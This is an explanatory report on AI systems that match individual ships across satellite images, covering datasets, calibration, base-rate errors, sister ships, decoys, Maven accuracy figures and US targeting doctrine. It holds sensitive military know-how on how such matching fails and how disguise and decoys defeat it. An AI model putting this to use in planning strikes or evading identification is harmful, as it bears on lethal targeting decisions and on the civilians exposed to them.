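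The artificial pictures contain no new observation of the ship. They reflect what the generating network learned about how ships tend to look on radar, so a distinctive antenna might appear wrongly or not at all. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SDF-Net* that image generation can introduce invented details that obscure the features needed to identify a ship. This warrants caution about MOS, although its higher scores suggest that its methods helped more than they hurt on this dataset.

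Chen and colleagues, several of whom worked on HOSS ReID, look for features of a ship that stay the same across sensors. SAR pictures contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by overlapping echoes. Because the radar looks sideways, tall parts of a ship can appear displaced, and strong echoes from metal corners can be much brighter than everything else. Glare and changing light affect optical pictures. But a ship is rigid, so its outline, proportions and superstructure layout should remain largely the same. Their network, SDF-Net, therefore compares the pattern of edges in its middle layers, after adjusting for differences in brightness, and combines it with details specific to each sensor. They report better results on HOSS ReID than earlier methods achieved.

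Their reasoning depends partly on satellites looking almost straight down, an assumption that fits optical satellites better than radar ones. It also suggests that warships of the same class would be hard to tell apart, because they share the outline and proportions that change least between sensors. The small differences between them are among the details that glare, speckle and displaced echoes are most likely to hide. Good results on a mixture of tankers, container ships and other vessels in port are therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish frigates of one class.

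Researchers developing new methods still rely on HOSS ReID. *Dual-Space Modality Consistency Learning for Universal Cross-Modal Re-Identification* (2026) uses it alongside CMShipReID, a set of drone pictures of 138 ships in visible light and two kinds of infrared. HOSS ReID has only 88 test ships, so repeated attempts to beat the previous score can favour methods that happen to suit those particular ships.

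*HOSS-Bench* applies a harder test to the same pictures. The query may show a ship that is not in the gallery, and the right answer is then "unknown". If the ship is in the gallery, it appears only in pictures from the other sensor, alongside pictures of several similar ships from the query's own sensor. Zhao and colleagues found that networks were most likely to make mistakes in this situation. *HOSS-Bench* retrained TransOSS, compared it with a newer general-purpose image network, and concluded that performance was still "insufficient" for realistic use on a continuing stream of ships, some of them new.

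### A larger collection of ships in port

If the difficulty lies in having only two very different sensor types, adding more could help. *SMART-Ship* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines images from five types: visible light, SAR, panchromatic, multispectral and near-infrared. A panchromatic sensor records one broad band of light in shades of grey, usually in fine detail, while a multispectral sensor records several narrower bands, usually more coarsely. The visible, SAR and panchromatic images have pixels of 0.8 metres on average, compared with 3 metres for the other two.

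SMART-Ship contains 1,092 sets of images, each with all five types aligned to show the same area. It includes outlines of 38,838 ships, sorted into 61 categories, but individual identities for only 566 vessels, modestly more than the 449 in HOSS ReID. The outlines and categories make it far richer than HOSS ReID for detection and classification, and the images can also support research on generating one image type from another.

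Like HOSS ReID, SMART-Ship is a poor test of recognising a ship on another voyage. It covers ships at berth, and the satellites took all the images in a set within a week. Fan and colleagues regard the short interval as an advantage because the images line up, which several of their other tasks require. Zhao and colleagues could not test MOS on SMART-Ship because the dataset was not yet public when they published the method in December 2025.

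### Matching ships in orbit by size and position

A satellite can also match ships using only their position, length and width, without comparing what they look like. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes software that did this aboard CogniSAT-6, a small satellite that photographed the same area twice. Most of the team worked for Ubotica Technologies, a space company, and the European Space Agency supported the project.

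A neural network on the satellite first finds the ships and measures them. The software then calculates a cost for pairing each ship in the first image with each ship in the second:

cost = distance / 20 km + length difference / (0.3 × average length) + width difference / (0.3 × average width)

The team set limits of 20 kilometres and 0.3, or 30%, for the in-orbit test. The software rules out any pair that exceeds them, then uses a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm to select the combination of pairs with the lowest total mismatch score.

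Suppose the first image shows a tanker 200 metres long and 32 metres wide. In the second image, the same tanker is 500 metres from its first position, but the software measures it as 190 by 30 metres. Another tanker is 800 metres from that first position and measures 199 by 32 metres. The correct pair has a mismatch score of 0.41 and the wrong pair 0.06. The software will choose the wrong tanker unless matching that tanker to a different ship in the first image gives a lower total score across all pairs. An extra kilometre adds only 0.05 to the score, so at this stage small errors in size affect the result much more than position does.

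The next step uses the ships' positions relative to one another. The software looks for a single shift that lines up as many pairs as possible, and drops pairs that do not fit it. This helps when the coordinates of the whole image are slightly off. A final check accepts only pairs that are within a kilometre of each other and differ in size by no more than 20%. At every step, the software ignores ships shorter than 60 metres.

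Under these rules, the system mostly recognises ships that have not moved. The satellite transmits only the unmatched ships after the second pass, because Castro Traba and colleagues treat the matched ones as stationary and therefore uninteresting. The system can alert people that a ship has arrived or left, but it cannot recognise that ship in another port.

The team tested the software on the ground with seven pairs of images containing 999 vessel data points, and in orbit with three pairs containing 242. They checked the matches against AIS records and counted them in two ways. A "real" match paired two detections of a ship with the same AIS identity. A "valid" match could also pair two different ships if they were similar in size and close enough in position. Precision and recall for valid matches exceeded 0.80 for all but one pair of images. The software therefore applied its rules well,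 but these figures do not measure how often it found the same ship.

At Dakar, where there were few ships, the software found eight of the ten matches that AIS confirmed. It also matched one dark vessel between the two images, which Castro Traba and colleagues present as confirmation that the method can track dark vessels. But the vessel had no AIS signal to confirm its identity, so the match shows only that a ship of about the same size was in about the same place on both occasions. It may well have been the same ship, especially in a quiet port, but the same evidence would be much weaker in a crowded one.

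Ships are harder to match at anchorages because ships of the same type tend to wait together. If one tanker leaves and a similar one takes its place, the software may report that nothing has changed. Castro Traba and colleagues attribute their considerably lower results for real matches than for valid ones to this clustering. At Khor Fakkan, in the United Arab Emirates, many of the ships were dark, and the team could not establish how many matches were right. Similar ships and inaccurate positions also made it hard to separate true from false matches in one pair of images of Port Said, Egypt.

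In another pair of images from Port Said, clouds covered most of the ships that AIS could confirm. The software at first found no correct matches. It was using a filter that kept only ships in the area common to both images, and errors in the satellite's pointing had put that area in the wrong place. After the team removed the filter, the software reported 11 matches, of which nine were correct, out of 30 real matches.

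Castro Traba and colleagues plan to add embeddings so that the software can also compare the ships' appearance. That could help distinguish two tankers of similar size but different deck layouts. It would help less with sister ships, where position may be the better clue as long as neither has moved.

### What armed forces are buying

On 1 September 2026, the satellite-imaging company Vantor (2026) announced a contract to supply its Maritime Sentry service to the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a US Navy technology centre. The service will support the centre's work with the Indian Navy and with other countries in the Indo-Pacific Partnership for Maritime Domain Awareness, which Australia, India, Japan and the United States launched to share information about shipping.

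Vantor says that Maritime Sentry combines optical and SAR satellite images with "AI-powered vessel fingerprinting" to detect ships repeatedly and track particular vessels over time. It says the service can follow dark vessels by the characteristics visible in the images. Users receive small pictures of the ships and accompanying data through systems they already have, including SeaVision, a US government application for sharing maritime information.

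This is a claim to recognise individual ships, since a fingerprint shared by every tanker of one type could not be used to follow a particular one. Vantor does not explain how it makes the fingerprints or say whether the service can match a ship between an optical and a SAR image, a task in which TransOSS's first choice was usually wrong. Its announcement contains no error rates or test results. Vantor has larger image archives than university researchers and can add AIS data, so its service could perform better, but the only evidence for this so far is the company's word.

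The press coverage adds little independent evidence. DefenseScoop's *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific* relies mainly on Will Cocos, who runs Vantor's US government business. He said the service already had American, foreign and private customers, but declined to give the contract's value, and the Navy did not respond to questions. He also said that "AI does not replace the operator" and that the software helps operators find what matters faster. He linked dark vessels to illegal fishing, trafficking and sanctions evasion as well as military activity. Neither Cocos nor the announcement describes the service as a way to select targets for attack.

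The same company, then called Maxar, announced a contract with NGA for a more modest service (Maxar, 2025). The service finds and counts objects at many locations, "primarily identifying various classes" of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, so it classifies ships rather than identifying particular ones.

Taiwan's new system also appears to identify types of object, not particular ships. According to UA.News' *Taiwan orders AI system to analyze PLA imagery*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, the defence ministry hired ThinkTron under a contract that took effect on 25 September 2026. The system will compare new satellite images with archived ones and flag changes for analysts. The ministry says the system will analyse 100 square kilometres within minutes. Unnamed people familiar with the project told the newspaper that it would detect aircraft, missile launchers, radar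 vehicles and ships longer than 10 metres.

TecnoAndroid's *Taiwan, l’IA scoverà navi e missili cinesi dalle foto satellitari* says the system must distinguish these four types of target and gives April 2027 as the completion date. At 0.75 metres a pixel, a 10-metre boat is only about 13 pixels long, which is enough to detect it but hardly enough to tell it from another boat of its kind. Comparing new images with archived ones could show that a berth held three warships last week and holds two now, but not which one left.

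The price is uncertain. UA.News reports 46.55 million New Taiwan dollars, about US$1.45 million, while the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *電展室決標衛星影像AI自動辨識系統 幾分鐘內辨識10X10km²軍事目標* gives more than 49.96 million. The Taiwanese report also says that ThinkTron usually works in fields such as disaster prevention, transport and water management, and that its image-recognition software has uses such as spotting landslides and classifying crops. The project is at the prototype stage, so no results are available yet to compare with the ministry's claims.

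Max Lo, who heads the Taiwan International Strategic Study Society, told the South China Morning Post that analysts could compare the system's findings with signals intelligence (intercepted radio and radar emissions). He said this would help them identify vessels when warships sail among civilian traffic or switch off AIS. By his account, the software would detect a warship, and analysts would use other intelligence to identify it.

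## What a match score establishes

Matching software scores how similar two pictures are. Its users need a different quantity, the probability that the pictures show the same ship. Estimating that probability requires information that the pictures do not contain, such as how many other ships are in the area and how many of them closely resemble the one sought.

### Similarity, confidence and probability

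A match score measures similarity. The earlier example with ships A, B and C compared embeddings by Euclidean distance, but many systems use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

similarity(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

Here |x| is the length of x, which equals √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²). Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0.

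In that example, the query showed ship A and had the embedding (2.0, 1.0). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the first gallery picture of ship A, 0.95 with ship C and 0.91 with ship B. It would be badly wrong to read 0.91 as a 91% chance that the query showed ship B. The ranking also depends on the measure, since ship C was the furthest away by Euclidean distance but ranks above ship B by cosine similarity.

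Confidence is a number, often a percentage, that software attaches to its own answer. It is reasonable to read that number as a probability only after someone has compared it with known answers.

The probability that two pictures show the same ship depends on the score and on the circumstances. A high score is strong evidence if the sought ship is a frigate and the other ships nearby are all tankers. It is much weaker evidence if a sister ship is in the same waters.

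The same score can also mean different things in different collections. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) tested a network that computes embeddings from a ship's sound instead of its picture. In one example from the IARA collection, two recordings of the same ship scored 0.80 and the best-matching wrong ship scored 0.68. In the ShipsEar collection, the network returned wrong ships at scores of 0.80 to 0.92. A threshold of 0.75 would have given the right answer in the IARA example but accepted all of those wrong ships in ShipsEar.

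The test was small because ShipsEar offered only 13 pairs of recordings of the same ship. The network appeared to do much better when a gallery mixed ShipsEar and IARA recordings, but it was partly recognising where a recording was made, since two ShipsEar recordings share the background of the same site and an IARA recording does not. Image matching carries a similar risk when ships are pictured at the same quay.

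### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence p:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Developers can calibrate a match score by collecting pairs of pictures that they know show either the same ship or different ships, grouping the pairs by score, and counting how many in each group show the same ship. If 1,000 pairs score about 0.85 and 300 of them show the same ship, a score of 0.85 corresponds to a 30% probability that two pictures show the same ship. That conversion holds only for pictures taken in similar conditions, with a similar mix of ships.

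A program's confidence can far exceed its accuracy when conditions change, as a US Air Force test showed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The test then used a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence implied that it was right 90% of the time.

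Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not establish which change caused the failure. He also did not say how many trials there were. The gap is still too wide for rounding to explain, and an officer who saw only the 90% would have had no warning of it.

More varied training pictures would help, but armed forces often cannot get them. Developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, while pictures of a rival's missiles are scarce and may all come from overhead. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly use artificial pictures to make up for missing ones. These can show an object from new angles and in different lighting, but they cannot add real details that nobody has recorded.

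### Answering "none of these"

Software that ranks a library always has a first choice, even when the library does not contain the ship. Confidence percentages can hide this. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each possible answer and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier trained to recognize three ships gives a picture raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Its confidence in the first ship is 94%. A picture of a different ship, not in its training data, gets raw scores of 2, −1 and −2. Each score is two points lower, so the picture resembles every known ship less, but the confidence in the first ship is still 94%. The confidence formula only compares the three known ships with one another and assigns no probability to the ship being none of them.

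A threshold on the similarity itself lets the software answer "none of these". In the earlier gallery, ship A's first picture was at a distance of 1.0 from the query and ship B's was at 1.5. With a limit of 1.2, the software would accept ship A. If the gallery held no pictures of ship A, the software would reject ship B and correctly answer "none of these". But if the gallery's only picture of ship A were the second one, at a distance of 2.5, the software would wrongly give the same answer.

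Rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the software's first choice is correct, does not measure how the software performs on ships outside the library. For that, a navy needs the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different ships that the software accepts as matches. It also needs the share of true matches that the software accepts at the same threshold.

Ranking can still be useful when a person makes the final choice. *A decision support system for ship identification* describes an older prototype that compared a ship's outline with 1,129 warship silhouettes, taken from line drawings, and listed the most similar for an operator. In some examples, ships of the same class ranked above the right one. The paper treats these results as about the best possible, which is reasonable for outlines, but the operator needed other evidence to name the ship. The prototype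 would also have produced a list for a ship that was not among the 1,129.

### When the sought ship is rare

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, contrasted his agency's work with a passport gate in an interview with The Cipher Brief. At the gate, a camera compares one traveller with one passport photograph, and the face fills about 80% of the view. An object that NGA must identify from space fills about 0.02%. In an image of 10 million pixels, the face would cover 8 million pixels and the object 2,000, a patch of about 45 by 45.

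Almost everyone at a passport gate is the person named in the passport, so most acceptances are correct even if the software sometimes errs. A match is more likely to be false in a search for one ship, even at the same error rates, because almost every vessel checked is the wrong one.

Suppose a navy is looking for one ship among 500 vessels. The system accepts the sought ship 95% of the time, and its false match rate is 1%. If it checks every vessel once, the expected numbers are:

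- correct alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alerts: 499 × 0.01 = 4.99
- share of alerts that are correct: 0.95 / (0.95 + 4.99) = 0.16

About 16% of alerts are correct, and the rest concern the wrong ship. An alert still gives the navy a lot of information, because it raises the probability that the vessel is the one it is looking for from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 6.

The navy could improve this with a lower false match rate or with a second look. The table assumes that the second look is independent of the first and that a vessel must pass both:

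| Check | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, 1% false match rate | 0.95 | 4.99 | 16% |
| One look, 0.1% false match rate | 0.95 | 0.499 | 66% |
| Two independent looks, 1% each | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 499 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0499 | 95% |

The second look removes 99 of every 100 wrong ships that passed the first. It also loses some correct alerts, because the sought ship passes both looks only about 90% of the time.

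The 66% is too high if the lower false match rate comes from a stricter threshold, since that would also reject more true matches. If the system then missed the sought ship 30% of the time, 58% of alerts would be correct.

The sought ship may also not be among the 500. If there is only an even chance that it is, about 9% of alerts are correct after one look at each ship with a 1% false-match rate.

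An accurate test result can still mislead. Suppose a developer tests the same system on pairs of pictures, and half the pairs show the same ship. The system accepts 95% of the matching pairs and 1% of the others, so 99% of the pairs it accepts are correct. In the search at sea, only 16% of accepted matches were correct, although the software and its error rates were the same. A confidence number calibrated on the developer's test would be far too high for the search.

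Very low false match rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent comparisons of different ships without one false match. A collection of 250 ships offers about 31,000 possible pairs, but these aren't independent because each ship appears in many of them, and the collection may contain few sister ships.

### Why a sister ship defeats the second look

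Two image checks are independent if a wrong ship that passed the first has only the usual 1% chance of passing the second. That may be true if the first error came from something accidental, such as glare across the deck. But a sister ship passes because she looks like the sought ship, and she will look like it in the next picture too.

Suppose one of the 499 other vessels is a sister ship that the system accepts 90% of the time. After two looks, the sister ship accounts for an expected 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 false alerts, and the other 498 vessels together account for 0.05. The expected number of correct alerts is still 0.90, so the share of alerts that are correct falls from 95% to 51%. A third look would raise that share only to 54%.

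Including the sister ship raises the average false match rate only from 1% to about 1.2%. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a rate of about 1% for a system that is little better than chance at telling these two ships apart. To detect this weakness, a navy would have to ask for the false match rate among ships of the same class.

The difficulty is much older than neural networks. *Probabilistic Reasoning About Ship Images* (2013) argues that the most useful system can distinguish similar types of ship, and that deciding between several types of cruiser with similar images is much harder than separating dissimilar ships. Sister ships are even harder to tell apart because they are the same type.

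Separate matches can be wrong for the same reason. Two pictures that one satellite takes within a minute share the same angle, light and haze. Two networks trained on the same pictures may have learned the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Pieces of evidence help most when they would be wrong for different reasons. A reliable report that the sister ship was in port that day would rule it out and return the figure to about 95%. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looked for several overlapping sources before he had high confidence in an identification. Those sources must be independent, because a crew can paint a false name on the hull and broadcast the same name on AIS, so that the two sources agree on a false identification.

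### Refits, old pictures and unfamiliar angles

The sought ship may have changed since its reference pictures were taken. New paint alters the colours that the Zagreb system compared, and a refit can add or remove the antennas and boats that distinguish sister ships. The ship's score against its old pictures then falls, so the system may miss it. If a sister ship still has the old arrangement, it may now resemble those pictures more than the sought ship does, and the system may pick the sister ship instead.

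HOSS ReID and SMART-Ship cannot measure this risk, because their pictures of any one ship span a week at most. To measure how quickly its library goes out of date, a navy would need pictures of the same ships taken over years, along with the dates each ship was in port or in the shipyard.

The labels in a library can also be wrong. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a paper on disguised uncrewed boats, notes that crews enter the name and vessel type in an AIS transponder by hand and that these entries are unreliable in practice. A library that took its labels from AIS would repeat the errors. The software could then match two pictures correctly but report the wrong name, and a higher match score would not reveal the mistake.

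An unfamiliar viewing angle hides some of a ship's features and changes the apparent shape of others. The silhouette prototype worked best when the camera was almost side-on to the ship, because a hull seen from ahead has a narrow outline with little to compare. *Probabilistic Reasoning About Ship Images* warns that people who know ships from the detailed views in reference books may not realise how hard it is to identify them in pictures taken in operations.

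Researchers have often tested ship matching in calmer conditions than a navy would meet. *A Transfer Learning-Based Approach to Marine Vessel Re-Identification* (2022) notes that earlier work used vessels that were moored or running smoothly. The study imitated a ship's sway at sea by rotating the vessels through a small angle. This is a useful test of tilt, but it does not show a side of the ship that is missing from the reference pictures.

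Bad weather can cause false matches as well as missed ships. Haze, spray and blur remove small details first, and those details are often the only visible difference between sister ships. Two different frigates may therefore look more alike in a poor picture than in a good one. A well-calibrated system would report lower confidence then, but the Air Force program's reported confidence stayed high when its data changed.

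### Decoys and disguise

An opponent can choose an appearance to mislead the software, whereas weather and refits change a ship's appearance without that aim. A decoy is meant to raise the score of the wrong object, while camouflage is meant to hide the right one or lower its score. Disguise can do both by making a vessel look less like itself and more like something harmless.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In an early exercise in late 2020, an algorithm picked out the target, an inflatable tank, in commercial satellite imagery. The algorithm found the decoy as intended, but if it accepts an inflatable tank as a tank, it has recognised only a shape, and an opponent can buy a decoy with the same shape.

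According to *When appearance and motion disagree*, disguise can mislead both cameras and human lookouts because the attacker controls how the vessel looks. Asking a person to look at the same picture is therefore a weak check against disguise, however carefully they look. The paper concludes that a confirming check must use evidence other than appearance, and it examines whether a vessel moves as its apparent type should.

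Radar can supply the range and bearing needed to calculate that movement, even though it does not reveal the type of vessel. A mismatch between movement and appearance is a reason for suspicion, though a real fishing boat can move oddly. A match proves less, since a disguised boat can move slowly. Movement can help check a vessel's type, but it would rarely distinguish two sister ships, which have much the same engines and hull.

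### The 60% figure for Maven

Most public figures on the accuracy of military systems in the field concern object recognition, and the best-known are for Maven. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported in March 2026 that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. According to the same data, Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility.

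Maven got about 40 in every 100 objects wrong, and the analysts got about 16 wrong. Military Times reported these figures in the present tense, but they describe models from 2024 or earlier. The article did not say how many images the test contained, which objects they showed or how the testers counted a missed object.

An even older figure comes from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews the book and reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early days, after the software first went to special operators in Somalia. That figure may not be comparable with the 60%. It is a share of what the software marked, while the 60% is a share of objects correctly identified, and the total may also include objects the software failed to mark.

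Such figures can go out of date quickly. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the first weeks after Russia's invasion in February 2022. US staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the algorithms then began to find Russian vehicles. A test in the first week would have measured different software from a test a few weeks later.

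Later official statements contain more about speed and procedure than about accuracy. CSIS reports that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the system has since improved dramatically "by all accounts". This comparison measures output per person, which could have risen as much even if the share of wrong detections had stayed constant. NGA lists among Maven's objectives models that "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figure. In The Cipher Brief, Whitworth measured progress by latency, the delay before the models produce detections, which had improved by 80% in a year.

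NGA has also begun to evaluate models formally. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency launched a pilot programme that August to accredit computer-vision models against a standard framework. According to MeriTalk, it has since drawn up formal criteria and a standard document for describing models, called a model card, and has accredited two models, including one in Maven. Accreditation is evidence that someone has examined the model against set criteria. Without seeing the criteria and results, an outsider cannot tell whether the 60% has risen to 65% or 95%.

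Even a current figure of this kind would not show how well Maven identifies individual ships, because object identification in such tests generally means naming the kind of object, such as a tank or a truck. A model could do that perfectly and still be unable to tell one destroyer from another of the same class. A model could also be good at matching individual ships that an analyst had already found but bad at finding them itself.

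Manson's account of work on ships points to the same limit. Developers adapted Maven algorithms to run on drones, trained them on pictures of Chinese vessels and demonstrated that they could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer. People also argued to her that in a Pacific war, once commercial ships had had time to leave an area, US forces might be ready to use algorithms that could detect something there but not tell which ship it was. The published transcript is machine-generated, so its wording may be slightly off.

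That argument replaces identification with an assumption about who is in the area. If 490 of the 500 vessels there are hostile, treating every detected vessel as hostile is right 98% of the time. If 100 of the 500 are civilian vessels that stayed, it is right 80% of the time, although the algorithm's performance has not changed.

### Figures from Ukraine

The figures from Ukraine come from a different kind of system, which mostly helps a small drone reach a vehicle or other object on land. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more". He attributed this to camouflage and said automatic targeting works in massive offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged.

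Matviyuk builds these systems, so he knows their weaknesses and has little commercial reason to exaggerate them. But he gave his estimate in an interview, without a count of targets or trials. He was also speaking of targets that the software fails to capture. A system that misses more than half of all targets could still be right almost every time it selects one, or it could often select the wrong thing. His estimate is consistent with either case. It is also not directly comparable with Maven's 60%, because the two figures did not come from the same test.

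Euromaidan Press, relaying a Forbes report, writes that developers claim a hit rate of 80% for drones equipped with AI. A hit rate measures whether the drone reached the object it was attacking, which could be the wrong object. The commander of a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard said a skilled pilot with good equipment could achieve the same rate. His unit had tried such a system a couple of times with inconclusive results, and it could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background.

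The software in these drones classifies and tracks targets, which is a narrower task than establishing their identity. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes target recognition that detects objects, identifies types of equipment and can lock on to a target up to 2 kilometres away. The Institute for the Study of War describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and tracks it as it moves.

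Locking on is a form of image matching, but it is easier than recognising a ship days later because the drone compares each new picture with one from moments before, when the object's position and the light were nearly the same. A successful lock means that the drone is still following the object it started with. If that object was a decoy or the wrong vehicle, even a perfect lock will guide the drone to it.

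## Locating a target and authorising a strike

A correct match does not establish that anyone may attack the ship. Locating a target means establishing what an object is and where it is. To authorise a strike, a person with command authority must decide that a particular attack may go ahead, with a particular weapon and at a particular time.

Locating a target and authorising a strike can each go wrong without the other. A location is correct if the ship is there, whoever reports it, but an authorisation also depends on who gives it and on what grounds. An officer might approve an unlawful attack on a ship that the software has identified correctly, or have good grounds for an attack that hits the wrong ship because of a false match. Locating a ship does not imply an attack, since a coastguard could use the same coordinates to send a lifeboat.

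### The decisions in between

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the decisions that US forces make between locating a target and authorising a strike. It may not be the current edition. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine chart (2025), only holders of a military access card can view current publications online. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a more detailed manual for the Army, Marines, Navy and Air Force, has restricted distribution.

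The procedure begins with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of forces from several services. The commander sets objectives and priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, and who else may approve an attack. The staff then work through a series of questions, some of them at the same time:

| Decision | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What does the ship do for the adversary, and what would an attack achieve? | Targeting and intelligence staff |
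| Vetting | Is the intelligence about the ship's function accurate? | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks them |
| Validation | Does an attack serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement? | A validation board, or operations staff when time is short |
| Weapon choice | Which weapon, and how many, would have the intended effect? | Weapons planners |
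| Civilian-harm estimate | Whom else might the attack hurt, and what else might it damage? | Trained and certified staff |
| Approval | May this attack go ahead? | The commander, or someone with delegated authority |
| Last checks | Is this still the right ship, and do the earlier answers still hold? | The attacking unit and its headquarters |

Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how forces may use force.

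During target development, the staff keep an electronic folder on each possible target, with its own identification code and the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. If the software correctly matches a frigate at sea to one in the navy's library, the staff know which folder to open and can add the sighting to it. They still don't know from the match what the frigate is doing for the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate a target's physical characteristics, such as size and shape, from its functional ones, which they call "often difficult to discern". For example, a frigate that escorts supply ships matters more than one whose engines have failed, but the two may look alike from above.

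A false match is especially harmful at this stage because it leads staff to open another ship's folder. Everything in that folder may be accurate, and later reviewers who check only the folder will not notice the mismatch.

Vetting is optional in the US procedure. The commander requests it for targets that the staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have both military and civilian uses. According to the Joint Chiefs, vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take resources away from the risky cases. The agencies explain the risk and uncertainty to the commander, but their answers do not limit the commander's authority to attack. A target can therefore go forward without vetting or despite an unfavourable answer. The Joint Chiefs' publication also describes planned targets as "properly vetted and validated", so it is unclear how often staffs skip vetting in practice.

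Image matching cannot replace vetting. If the folder describes a merchant ship as a naval supply vessel, a match can confirm that the ship at sea is the one in the folder's photograph, but not that it ever worked for the navy or still does.

Validation checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if some actions against it are prohibited, such as using a certain weapon. The no-strike list names things that forces must not attack, such as hospitals. An image match helps by giving the staff the name of a ship to look up. People who know far more about the ship than its appearance must make the legal judgement.

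The no-strike list also changes which software error is worse, because missing a protected ship is more serious than mistaking another ship for one. A cautious navy therefore needs a loose matching threshold when it looks for protected ships, but a strict one when it searches for an enemy frigate. Even with a loose threshold, the lack of a match is weak evidence that a ship is unprotected, because the library may not contain every protected ship.

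The weapons planners use computer models that take in the target's size, shape and hardness, along with the weapon's range, height and angle of approach. A correct match helps them because the library may hold the ship's exact dimensions and construction, which a satellite picture shows only roughly. The Joint Chiefs warn that each estimate applies to particular conditions and that small differences can change the result. For instance, a picture of the hull would not show that the ship had just loaded ammunition.

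The estimate of civilian harm depends even less on the ship's identity. The software could identify the ship correctly without anyone knowing who is aboard. Detection software can count the other vessels in a satellite image, but a ferry could come near after the image was taken. Even with an estimate, the doctrine does not let anyone authorise a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" when civilians might be killed or injured. If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision.

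For planned attacks, approval begins with a ranked list of targets. The commander can approve, reject or change the list, and subordinate commands then assign forces and issue orders. Commanders may also spare a target for reasons unrelated to the law or the target's identity. For example, if a navy is reading a ship's radio traffic, sinking the ship ends that source of intelligence. Under the doctrine, commanders should consider such losses before they attack.

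### Positive identification and the last checks

Image matching contributes most directly to positive identification, which the Joint Chiefs define as identification based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics. The evidence can include visual recognition, the target's electronic emissions, and systems that exchange coded signals to tell friend from foe. A match is a kind of visual recognition, so it can form part of a positive identification, or perhaps all of one if the commander's criteria allow it.

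The definition contains no percentage. In the earlier example with a sister ship, two image checks left about an even chance that an alert was for the right frigate. Better calibration could make that figure more accurate, but the commander would still have to decide whether an even chance was enough. It might reasonably be enough to send a drone for a closer look but not to fire a missile.

Before an attack, US forces also need combat identification accurate enough to support the decision to engage, and they continue it during the attack in case anything changes. The staff check whether attacking the target would still serve the commander's objectives, whether they have located it accurately, and whether the attack would interfere with other friendly operations. A ship that has stopped to take survivors aboard may still match its reference picture perfectly, but the reasons for attacking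 it may no longer hold.

These checks have to be much more recent for a ship than for a building. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, from interviews with former military officials, that reviewers recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A ship moving at 20 knots can travel 480 nautical miles in 24 hours, so the staff would have to find and identify it again.

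### Planned targets and targets that appear

US doctrine splits deliberate targets into scheduled and on-call ones, and dynamic targets into unscheduled and unanticipated ones:

- A scheduled target has a set time of attack, such as a warship that the force plans to strike at her berth at 02:00.
- An on-call target has a plan of attack but no set time, such as a frigate that the force expects to find at sea.
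- An unscheduled target is already on a target list, but the commander did not select it for attack in the current cycle.
- An unanticipated target is one that the staff did not know about or did not expect in the area, so it is on no list.

Image matching matters most for on-call ships. The staff may have chosen the weapon, consulted the lawyers and prepared the order before anyone finds a particular frigate. Once the software identifies a ship as that frigate, all the preparation applies to that ship. If the match is wrong, careful planning does not help, because the staff planned to strike a different ship. Even if the match is right, the estimate of civilian harm may be out of date, since it depends on where the frigate is found and what is around her.

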